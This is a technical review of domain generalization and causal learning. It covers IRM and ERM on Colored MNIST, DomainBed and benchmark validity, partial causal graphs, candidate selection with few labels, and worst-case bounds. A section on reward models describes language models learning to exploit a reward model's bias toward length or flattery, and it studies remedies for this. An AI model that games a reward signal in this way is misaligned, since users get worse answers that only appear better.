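The scores near 52% are averages over three held-out environments, so they don't necessarily mean the models are guessing. When the environment with reversed colours is in the training data, colour matches the label about half the time, so ERM learns the shape and should score about 75%. When the reversed environment is held out, ERM relies on colour and should score about 10%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is about 53%.

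*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that several standard methods were accurate in two environments but failed in a third, where the link between colour and label was reversed. Adding a training environment where colour matches the label 70% of the time did not help, but adding one where it matches only 20% of the time brought the worst accuracy much closer to the others, because the training data then included an example of the reversal.

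As in the linear tests, models that use the spurious feature score higher on held-back training data. A model that follows colour scores about 85%, while one that ignores it scores at most 75%, so choosing settings by this score means rejecting exactly those at which IRM succeeds.

Leaving out each training environment in turn has the same fault when colour predicts the label in both. When colour misleads in one of them, a model trained on either environment will fail on the other. The settings that score best may then be ones that barely train the model, which would explain why the average falls to about 35%.

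IRM wins clearly only when the developer chooses its settings with labelled images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, but they include it to show what a better selection rule might achieve. They limit each method to 20 looks at the test data. Even then, IRM's small advantage in the overall average comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM averages 69.0%.

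Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. Any rule for choosing them needs an assumption about how the new environment will differ from the old ones.

### Why ordinary training may suit photographs

The way people label photographs may explain part of ERM's success. Arjovsky and colleagues note that people labeled most image datasets by looking at the images. The image therefore causes the label, and people label a given image in much the same way wherever it comes from. This keeps the distribution of the label given the image stable, so ERM has a good chance of learning it.

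They contrast this with a model that predicts the result of a biopsy from an X-ray. The biopsy result does not depend on the X-ray image, so the relation between them can change from one hospital to another. Multi-environment training can help more in this case.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly observe that in the DomainBed datasets other than Colored MNIST, the environments change how the images look but probably not their correct labels. A network trained on photographs has trouble with a cartoon of a dog because it has seen few drawings, and IRM's penalty does not supply more. In Colored MNIST, the colour depends on the label after some labels have been randomly flipped, so it carries information about the label that the shape does not.

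### Results since DomainBed

Five years later, Vuong and colleagues found that methods designed for new environments still had not consistently beaten ERM when researchers chose settings fairly. They report that ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, beat both by a large margin. A version that needs less computation averages the weights of a single network at different points in its training.

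Their explanation is that with few training environments, invariance penalties can discard features that would have worked in the new environment. Several networks together tend to retain more useful information than one.

This theory assumes that one predictor is best in every environment. Colored MNIST violates this assumption because the best predictor in each environment uses colour, and the right weight on colour differs between environments. The theory therefore fits photographs with human labels better than cases with strong spurious features.

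*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) reports another problem. Many methods did learn representations that were invariant across the training environments, but not across unseen ones.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for environments that differ both in how common each class is and in what its members look like. The paper reports the best results so far on standard benchmarks.

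Their theory gives little reason to expect this, so the support for the method comes mainly from its experiments. The theory bounds the distance between two environments' features by a sum that includes the diameter of the whole feature space. No two distributions in that space can be further apart than its diameter, so the bound holds for any features and cannot show that the method brings environments closer.

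Pretraining makes results on held-out environments harder to interpret. A network pretrained on millions of pictures may already have learned from images like those in the held-out environment. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) warns that information about the test data can leak through both pretraining and the choice of settings. Yu suggests starting from weights learned without labels and testing each trained model in several environments.

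### Can these benchmarks reward causal features?

ERM's strong results would mean little if relying on spurious features never lowered a model's accuracy on the benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks have this flaw. They look for a sign called "accuracy on the line", which means that across many models, higher accuracy in the training environments goes with higher accuracy in the new one.

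A calculation with the training data of Colored MNIST shows why this is a warning. Suppose a model follows colour for some images and shape for the rest. Shape is right 75% of the time in every environment, and colour is right 85% of the time in training.

| Share of images for which the model follows colour | Training | New environment, colour right 80% | New environment, colour right 50% | New environment, colour right 10% |
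|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 77.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 85% | 80% | 50% | 10% |

Colour is less reliable in all three new environments than in training. But where it is still right 80% of the time, models that use it more do better both there and in training, so a benchmark built on that environment would reward using the spurious feature. Relying on colour lowers accuracy only when colour is right less than 75% of the time, because shape is then the better guide.

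Salaudeen and colleagues derive a general condition of this kind. According to a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the condition is that the non-causal correlations reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to the noise. When it holds, "accuracy on the line" disappears.

The researchers checked datasets from DomainBed and another collection, WILDS. They found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets, and only a few met their condition. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of what the other datasets miss. A model meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Such a model fails on undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

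Salaudeen and colleagues advise against averaging results over datasets, because the average hides results on the few that test for spurious features. DomainBed's headline figures are averages over seven datasets, one of which is Colored MNIST, where IRM could win. The latest version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends building new benchmarks from natural interventions, such as data from before and during a pandemic.

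The criticism is about what the benchmarks measure, and it does not show that causal methods would perform best on better benchmarks. A developer whose new environment resembles the old ones can still learn from a dataset with accuracy on the line that ERM is likely to work there.

Averages can also hide failures within a single dataset. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of images on which accuracy on the line does not hold. In some benchmarks, these groups made up more than half of the test set. Within them, models that were more accurate in training were less accurate in the new environment.

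For example, suppose colour gives the right answer for 70% of the images in a group that makes up 55% of the test set, and for 90% of the remaining images. Shape gives the right answer for 75% of the images in both groups. Switching from shape to colour raises overall accuracy from 75% to 79% but lowers it on the larger group from 75% to 70%. A search for groups like this will find some by chance, so it matters that the images in the groups also had something recognisable in common.

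### Benchmarks that disagree

The choice of benchmark can also reverse the ranking of methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds, which tests whether a model identifies birds by their backgrounds, was the second worst on another benchmark, NICO++. These benchmarks score a method by its accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately in the test data, such as birds on an unusual background, rather than in a held-out environment.

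Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- An ordinary ERM model should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks where the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty.

They measure that difficulty with a number K, which compares an ERM model with a model trained with extra weight on small groups. K is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the reweighted model assigns to the worst group's correct labels to the probability the ERM model assigns to them. When K is near zero, reweighting makes little difference, so the spurious correlation is probably not what makes the task hard.

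The table shows six benchmarks. Spread is the standard deviation in percentage points. A higher agreement score means the benchmark agrees more with others that have a similar K.

| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM's accuracy between groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy between methods | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (images) | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
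| CivilComments (text) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST (images) | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| ImageNetBG (images) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. MultiNLI fails only the last. Methods get different scores on it, but those scores do not match results on similar benchmarks.

The agreement score has a weakness too, because benchmarks that share a flaw will agree with one another. Waterbirds' agreement score may also be higher because Bell and colleagues made a near copy of it with different backgrounds, which has the same K and the same score.

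They suggest that developers calculate K for their own data and choose a method that does well on the benchmark with the closest value. This requires group labels, such as a record of the background in each photograph.

### Where causal assumptions enter a language model

Nobody can give a large language model a full causal graph, because it learns from so much text and is so opaque. But Binkyte and colleagues describe three stages at which developers can still use causal assumptions.

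| Stage | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, on a large body of text | Changes the data | Add copies of sentences with one detail altered, so that an unwanted correlation becomes weaker |
| Post-training, which shapes the model's answers | Restricts how answers may respond to a change in the prompt | Replacing "he" with "she" in a request for a recommendation letter should not change how strong the letter is |
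| Auditing of the finished model | Alters the model's internal values and observes the effect | Find out whether a part of the network that responds to gender influences the letter |

A change to the pre-training data can affect every later use of the model, but suitable data are scarce and expensive. Post-training needs less data and works directly on the model's answers. Auditing can reveal a problem even if nobody considered causes during training, but it does not fix it. Targeting a single concept inside the network is also hard, because one internal pattern often represents several concepts.

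These interventions apply causal knowledge to particular details and leave the rest of the text alone. Someone has to decide that gender should not affect the letter and that work experience should. Binkyte and colleagues therefore expect practical systems to combine implicit training at scale with explicit constraints in a few places. They also acknowledge the opposing view, that larger models will make causal methods unnecessary.

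### Reward models and long answers

Such constraints suit reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer a person preferred, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

If people usually preferred the longer answer, the reward model can learn to reward length. The language model will then write longer answers whether or not they are better. This kind of shift is more dangerous than a move to a new hospital, because the training itself pushes the answers towards whatever the reward model overrates.

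Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 80 of 100 training pairs. A reward model that always picks the longer answer would be right 80% of the time. On unfamiliar prompts that call for brief replies, the longer answer might be better in only 30% of pairs, so the model's accuracy would fall to 30%.

One remedy starts with writing down a small causal graph of three variables: content, length and people's preferences. Content and length may both affect preferences, and the developer wants to keep only the effect of content. The developer can then apply counterfactual data augmentation in two ways.

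The simpler way is to pad an answer with empty sentences and train the reward model to score the long and short versions equally. Any reward for length alone then increases the training loss. Longer answers can still score higher when they add useful content, because the padding used in training adds none.

The other way is to pad the worse answer until it is longer than the better one, and keep the original preference. If the developer adds padded versions of 60 of the 80 pairs in which the better answer was longer, there are 160 pairs in total, and the better answer is longer in half of them. If the developer adds padded versions of all 80, the share falls to 80 in 180, or 44%, and the reward model may learn to favour short answers.

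An invariance method does not need a list of unwanted variables. The developer divides the prompts into groups, such as factual questions and requests for essays, and looks for a reward whose relation to people's preferences is the same in every group. If people prefer the longer answer in 60% of the factual pairs and 95% of the essay pairs, the link between length and preference varies, and a method such as IRM can penalise it. If they prefer it in 80% of pairs in both groups, the link looks stable and the method keeps it.

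The two remedies therefore correct different biases. Flattery stands here for a bias that nobody thought to list.

| Bias in people's preferences | Pairs built from a list of unwanted variables | Invariance across groups of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Length, with a different strength in each group | Can remove it | Can remove it |
| Length, equally strong in every group | Can remove it | Cannot detect it |
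| Flattery, with a different strength in each group | Leaves it in place | Can remove it |
| Flattery, equally strong in every group | Leaves it in place | Cannot detect it |

The case in the second row may well be common, because the same people often judge every group of prompts and apply the same tastes to each. When it occurs, it is safer to state a known bias, such as length, as a variable.

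### Reasoning problems in unfamiliar settings

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) presents a method for reasoning problems that uses both ideas by creating its own environments from small graphs. The method is for distillation, in which a small language model learns from a larger one's worked solutions. A model that has learned a calculation with dollar amounts may fail when the same calculation involves drug doses.

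Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4.5 reduce each of 50,000 problems to a graph of its logical steps, and then write four new problems with the same graph, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science. The arrows show how the steps of an argument depend on one another, so these are not causal graphs of how the data arose. But the graphs do specify what should stay the same when the subject changes.

During training, the method compares the gradients from the four versions. If the versions disagree about how to change a parameter, the method makes a smaller change. It multiplies the average gradient by exp(−0.5 V), where V is the variance of the four gradients. The factor is 1 when they agree exactly and about 0.14 when V is 4. (The method is unrelated to the one called IGA in the linear tests of invariance methods.)

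The table gives accuracy on unfamiliar problems from three reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1% | 61.2% | 70.3% |
| IRM | 69.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| V-REx | 69.8% | 64.9% | 73.1% |
| Rewritten problems, ordinary averaging of gradients | 75.1% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| Reduced changes, but random problems grouped together | 73.6% | 69.0% | 76.3% |
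| Full method | 79.4% | 74.8% | 82.1% |

IRM and V-REx each beat ordinary fine-tuning here by 2 to 5 percentage points. Training on the four rewritten versions, without any special treatment of the gradients, beat it by about 9 points on average, and the full method beat it by about 13. Performance fell by almost 6 points when problems were grouped at random instead of by shared logic.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how much the model's internal representation of a problem varies with the problem's subject, and found about a fifth as much variation as with ordinary fine-tuning. The accuracy figures are better evidence, because a model could lower this measure just by shrinking all its internal values.

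When they let versions of the same problem appear in both the training and the test data, accuracy rose by about 10 points. The small model then scored 89.2% on ARB, above the 88.7% of GPT-4.5, which had generated its training problems. Part of that score came from problems the small model had already seen in another setting, so any test built from rewritten examples needs to keep all versions of a problem on the same side of the training/test split.

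## What can be gained from part of a graph?

A developer usually knows only part of the causal graph. An expert may be sure that smoking causes lung cancer and that a new scanner will change the image measurements, but unsure about a dozen other arrows. The d-separation test then can't identify one stable feature set, but it can list sets that might be stable, and labelled data from a few patients at the new hospital may be enough to choose among them.

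### From one feature set to a list

To build the list, Kostin and colleagues go through every combination of graph and shift set that the developer cannot rule out. For each one, they find the largest feature sets that pass the d-separation test, and they pool the results. In the skin-cancer example, suppose the developer knows the graph and knows that the causes X₁ and X₂ and the symptom X₃ shift, but is unsure whether the symptom X₄ does. The largest stable set is {X₁, X₂} if X₄ shifts and {X₁, X₂, X₄} if it doesn't, so the list has two sets.

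The list gets longer as the developer knows less about the graph, up to all sixteen feature sets in this example. When the target's mechanism stays the same, every set on the list includes every known cause, so each known cause halves the number of possible sets. With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 possible sets if the developer knows nothing about the graph and at most 32,768 if the developer knows five causes.

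Data from several environments can also shorten the list. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) reports only the features that all the passing subsets share, while Kostin and colleagues keep the subsets themselves. In the skin-cancer example with two training populations, ICP would report only X₁, even though {X₁, X₂, X₄} passes.

Every list also includes the set of all features, because it may predict best if the shift is small. Even a developer who knows the whole graph and the shift set therefore has two candidates, because the size of the shift is unknown. Some graphs leave many more. If a disease causes all d features and any of them may shift, each of the 2ᵈ feature sets predicts best at some possible new hospital.

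### Choosing from the list with a few labelled patients

Suppose the developer has plenty of training data and n labelled patients from the new hospital. The procedure of Kostin and colleagues works as follows:

1. Fit one linear regression for each candidate set, using the training data.
2. Split the n patients into two halves. On the first half, fit a local regression that uses all d features and no training data.
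3. Discard every candidate whose predictions are further from the local regression's than the uncertainty in the local regression can explain. This limit is proportional to d/n. If no candidates are left, use the local regression.
4. On the second half, form a weighted average of the M remaining candidates, giving more weight to those with lower error. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from the average. The limit is now proportional to log(M)/n, which is usually stricter.
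5. Repeat step 4 until no more candidates drop out, and use the average. If a round would discard all of them, use the candidate closest to the average.

Step 3 guards against negative transfer, which means doing worse with the training data than without it.

The averaging in step 4 makes a large difference. If the developer instead picks the candidate with the lowest error on the n patients, its expected error can exceed the best candidate's by about √(log(M)/n). Averaging reduces this excess to about log(M)/n. With 16 candidates and 100 patients, and ignoring constants, that is a drop from 0.17 to 0.03.

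### How many patients the choice takes

A candidate's margin Δ is the amount by which its expected squared error at the new hospital exceeds that of the best candidate. The main result shows that, if there is plenty of training data and the best candidate is close to the best possible linear predictor, the procedure does as well as the best candidate once the other candidates' margins exceed roughly log(M)/n. Candidates with smaller margins may survive, but they add at most about log(M)/n to the error. The result also guarantees that the procedure's error is never much worse than a local regression's.

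Comparing two candidates shows where the 1/n comes from. Suppose one is the best possible predictor, with errors of variance σ², and the other's predictions differ from it by Δ in mean square. Over n patients, the worse candidate's total squared error is higher by nΔ on average, but chance moves this difference up or down by about 2σ√(nΔ). The average difference clearly exceeds this chance variation only when n is well above 4σ²/Δ. For σ² = 1, comparing the two totals identifies the better candidate 95% of the time when n is about 11/Δ, which is 11 patients for Δ = 1, 110 for Δ = 0.1 and 1,100 for Δ = 0.01.

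Kostin and colleagues prove that no other method avoids this. With two candidates and fewer than some constant times 1/Δ patients, there are cases in which any method that picks one of the two has a substantial chance of picking the worse one. Methods that may output something other than the two candidates do little better, because in some cases they have a substantial chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8. The proof covers only lists of two, and whether longer lists require the factor log(M) remains open.

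When the margin is small, picking the wrong candidate worsens the result by only Δ, but the list also offers no reliable advantage over using any one of its candidates.

A local regression needs about d/ε patients to come within ε of the best possible error, or 2,000 patients for d = 20 features and ε = 0.01. If the list contains a candidate that accurate, the number of patients needed depends on d and the margins but not on ε, so it could be far smaller when the margins are large.

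The logarithm also limits how much partial knowledge can reduce the number of labelled patients needed. With 20 features, log(M) is 13.9 for the full list and 10.4 when five causes are already known, so knowing those five reduces the number of patients by about a quarter. The reduction may be even smaller, because M counts only the candidates that survive step 3, and the data may eliminate most of the bad ones anyway. Computation falls by more, since the developer fits 32,768 regressions instead of about a million.

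### The skin-cancer example in numbers

Suppose the developer knows the graph and the shift set, so the candidates are the stable set {X₁, X₂, X₄} and the set of all four features. The two causes and X₃ shift by t. The last column, calculated from the example's equations, gives roughly how many labelled patients are needed for the better candidate to have the lower total squared error 95% of the time.

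| Shift t | Error with all four features | Error with the stable set | Margin | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 320 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 28 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 0.50 | 2.61 | 2 |

The choice is hardest at t = 1, near the break-even point, but a mistake there raises the error by only 0.06. The 320 patients are also more than the rule of 11σ²/Δ gives. The rule relies on the better candidate being close to the best possible predictor, whose error here is 0.33. At t = 1, both candidates are too far from that predictor relative to the small difference between their errors.

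Kostin and colleagues ran their procedure on this example with 1,000 training patients and either four or eight labelled patients from the new population. They compared three lists: the two-set list, the eight sets that contain X₁, and all sixteen sets. For small shifts, all three lists did about as well as the model with all four features. For large shifts, all three reached the stable set's error of 0.5, even the list of all sixteen sets, which uses no causal knowledge. The lists differed only for medium shifts. With four labelled patients, the error for these shifts rose above the stable set's, generally by more for longer lists. With eight, the differences were smaller.

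In this example, knowing more of the graph helped when the shift was large enough to cause harm but too small for data from a few patients to reveal the bad candidates.

A large shift quickly makes the unstable sets easy to spot, because their errors grow with t². But the errors of {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄} stay at 1 and 0.5 however large the shift is, so telling those two sets apart takes as many patients after a large shift as after a small one.

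### Experiments on real data

Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on a light tunnel, which is a box containing a light source, polarising filters and sensors. Its causal graph is known from the physics. The task was to predict one sensor's reading, using 10,000 measurements from each of three training environments. They used ICP's tests to list the candidates. In a new environment with a strong shift, the ordinary model trained on the pooled data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and the model restricted to ICP's shared features. The procedure had a low error with only a few labelled measurements. With more, it also did better than picking the candidate with the lowest error.

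A second experiment used photographs from inside the tunnel to predict the brightness of the light. The 21 candidates came from applying ERM, IRM and GroupDRO to each of the seven possible combinations of the three training environments. When trained on all three environments, the methods produced nearly identical models with high error. The procedure moved smoothly from the best candidate to the local model as the number of labelled photographs grew. Picking the candidate with the lowest error led to negative transfer.

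In a third experiment, on the activity of ten genes, ICP rejected every subset. The researchers therefore kept all 512 subsets of the nine features, which means they used no causal knowledge.

These experiments are better evidence for the selection procedure than for the value of causal knowledge, because none compares a list shortened by causal knowledge with the full list. The researchers also had to estimate the limits in steps 3 and 4 from the few labelled examples, and these estimates may not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

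### Worst-case bounds when there are no labels

The developer can't test the candidates without labelled patients from the new hospital, but may still be able to calculate how badly each could do there. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, by Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, does this with a selection diagram, which is the causal graph with the shifting variables marked.

Their program represents each variable's mechanism with a neural network. If the diagram has no arrow from s to a variable, the new environment must use the same network for that variable as the training environment does. The other networks can differ. The program then searches for a new environment that fits the diagram and the training data but makes the classifier's error as large as possible.

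In one of their examples, a yes-or-no target depends on ten causes and a hidden variable. The feature W, whose mechanism shifts, depends on the same hidden variable. The symptom Z copies the target 90% of the time and W otherwise. The table gives the error rates of three classifiers.

| Features used | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | One new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
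| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The program put the worst-case error of the classifier that uses Z at about 5%, but the true figure is 10%. Z is wrong only when it copies W, which happens 10% of the time, and W differs from the target. The diagram allows W to differ from the target every time, so the error can reach 10%. Z is still a better choice than the causes, but the example shows that a search can miss the worst environment and report a bound that is too low.

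The same program can train a classifier. It finds the worst environment for the current classifier, generates data from it, retrains the classifier to do well in all the environments generated so far, and repeats. On Colored MNIST, the first generated environment linked colour to the label almost perfectly, so the classifier learned colour. The next environment reversed the link. After training on both, the classifier relied on the digit's shape and had a worst-case error of about 25%, the best possible. The program estimated worst-case errors of 95% for ERM, 90% for GroupDRO and 65% for IRM. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because they gave their method a diagram that marked colour as unstable.

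The method needs the full causal graph, and the researchers leave partly known graphs to future work. A developer with a short list of possible graphs could calculate the bound for each and take the largest. The result would be valid as long as the true graph is on the list and each search finds the true worst case. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) includes an algorithm that computes similar bounds on a different quantity, the effect of an action in a new environment.

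### Shifts that the training data never showed

A developer may also not know the direction of future shifts. Anchor regression protects against shifts in the directions in which the training environments differed. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) ask how well any method can do when the new environment also shifts in other directions. They study linear models in which hidden variables may affect both the features and the target.

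Suppose the average dose of a drug is the same at every training hospital. Within each hospital, doses have variance 1, and patients' health is 0.5 higher for each extra unit of the drug. Part of this 0.5 may be the drug's causal effect β, and the rest may be due to a hidden variable, such as the severity of the illness. The data fit any value of β, and the developer assumes only that it lies between −1 and 1.

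Now a new hospital gives every patient s extra units. A predictor that puts weight b on the dose has an expected squared error of

constant + (b − 0.5)² + s²(β − b)².

The last term is largest when β and b have opposite signs, which makes it s²(1 + |b|)². The best weight for the worst case is then as follows.

| Extra dose s | Best weight b |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.71 or more | 0 |

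At s = 2, keeping the weight of 0.5 can add 9 to the constant, while ignoring the dose adds at most 4.25. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang prove more generally that the best predictor ignores the features in unseen directions if the shifts in those directions are large, and uses them partially if the shifts are smaller.

They tested this on gene-expression data by predicting the expression of each of 28 genes from that of three others. The training data came from unmodified cells and from cells with one of those three genes knocked out. When the test data contained only the same knockout, anchor regression and a related method were the most accurate. When some of the test cells had a different knockout, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the new predictor did best. Its lead grew with the share of cells that had an unfamiliar knockout. Anchor regression can therefore reduce accuracy if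 the developer is wrong about where the shifts will occur.

### Learning the graph and the predictor together

Instead of listing possible graphs, a developer can try to learn one while training the predictor. Ge, Arık and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Structure Learning for Better Generalization and Causal Explainability*, train a neural network in each environment to reconstruct every variable from the others. The strengths of the connections form a matrix W, which the method turns into a graph. A penalty keeps most connections at zero, and another discourages cycles by pushing this quantity towards zero:

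h(W) = trace(exp(W∘W)) − number of variables,

where W∘W squares each entry of W. The quantity is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. For two variables joined by a single arrow of strength 1, it is 0. If there are arrows of strength 1 in both directions, it is about 1.09.

The environments share the network layer that selects the inputs for the target, so a feature that predicts the target in only one environment is less useful to that layer. After training, the method treats the features with strong enough connections as the target's causes and retrains the last part of the predictor on them.

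Ge and colleagues report that this reduced the squared error by up to about 80% compared with other methods when the test data differed greatly from the training data, though the typical improvement is smaller. The method aims to use only the target's causes, so it gives up the accuracy that stable symptoms would add.

If there are no environment labels, the method creates environments by clustering the data. If the clusters depend on the target or its symptoms, a true cause can look unstable, as with the specialist and general hospitals discussed earlier.

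### When an expert or a language model draws the graph

A developer can also ask an expert or a language model about each possible arrow. Even a reliable adviser is likely to make a mistake when there are many possible arrows. If each of ten answers has a 90% chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Use What You Know*, recommend asking whether one variable affects another at all, directly or through other variables. This is often easier to answer than whether the effect is direct. Almost everyone agrees that smoking causes cancer, but an arrow showing a direct effect of smoking on cancer is wrong once the graph includes the biological steps in between. The order of events also rules out many effects, because a later measurement cannot affect an earlier one. Ten variables measured one after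 another have 90 possible effects on each other, and the order alone rules out 45.

How much harm an adviser's mistake does depends on what the mistake is and whether there are labelled patients. Without labels, a missing arrow from s does more harm than an unnecessary one. In the skin-cancer example, suppose a developer gets advice from a language model that the symptom X₃ doesn't shift. If the advice is wrong, a developer who follows it has an error of 3.11 at t = 5, instead of the 0.5 that comes from leaving X₃ out. If the advice is right, a developer who leaves X₃ out anyway has an error of 0.5 instead of 0.33.

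With a few labels, the developer can put both feature sets on the list, and at t = 5 about two labelled patients are enough to choose between them. It therefore makes sense to treat an answer as certain only if there is very little doubt about it, and to leave the other arrows open.

A false claim that a variable is a cause is harder to correct, because every set on the list includes every variable marked as a cause. If the language model wrongly identifies X₃ as a cause of the disease, all eight remaining sets contain it, and the error of each grows with the square of the shift, so choosing carefully among them doesn't help. The comparison with the local regression in step 3 can still reveal the mistake, but only if there are enough labelled patients to make that regression useful.

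### Causal foundation models

Partial graphs can also guide a newer kind of model. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes neural networks that learn from many artificial datasets with known causal mechanisms. These networks then estimate the effect of a treatment in a new dataset without further training.

Earlier versions either assumed a particular kind of graph or could not use a developer's knowledge of the graph. Reuter and colleagues add an input with one entry for each ordered pair of variables. The entry is 1 if the developer knows the first variable affects the second, −1 if the developer knows it does not, and 0 if the developer doesn't know.

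The simplest example has a treatment T and an outcome Y = 0.25T + noise. If the data fit T → Y and Y → T equally well, the network gives each direction a weight of one half. Suppose someone sets T to 2. The outcome is 0.5 on average if T causes Y and 0 if Y causes T, so the network's average prediction is 0.25. Giving the network the correct direction, T → Y, raises its average prediction to the correct value, 0.5.

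Reuter and colleagues report that one network given this input matched networks trained for particular causal structures, and that even partial information improved the estimates substantially. Their method assumes no hidden variables, which is rarely true of hospital records.

Another limitation is that these networks estimate what would happen if someone set the treatment and every other mechanism stayed the same, which is not what a hospital asks when it adopts a predictor. The estimates are useful if the new hospital differs only in how it prescribes a drug. If its scanner or its patients' unrecorded illnesses also differ, the developer still has to work out which estimates hold there.
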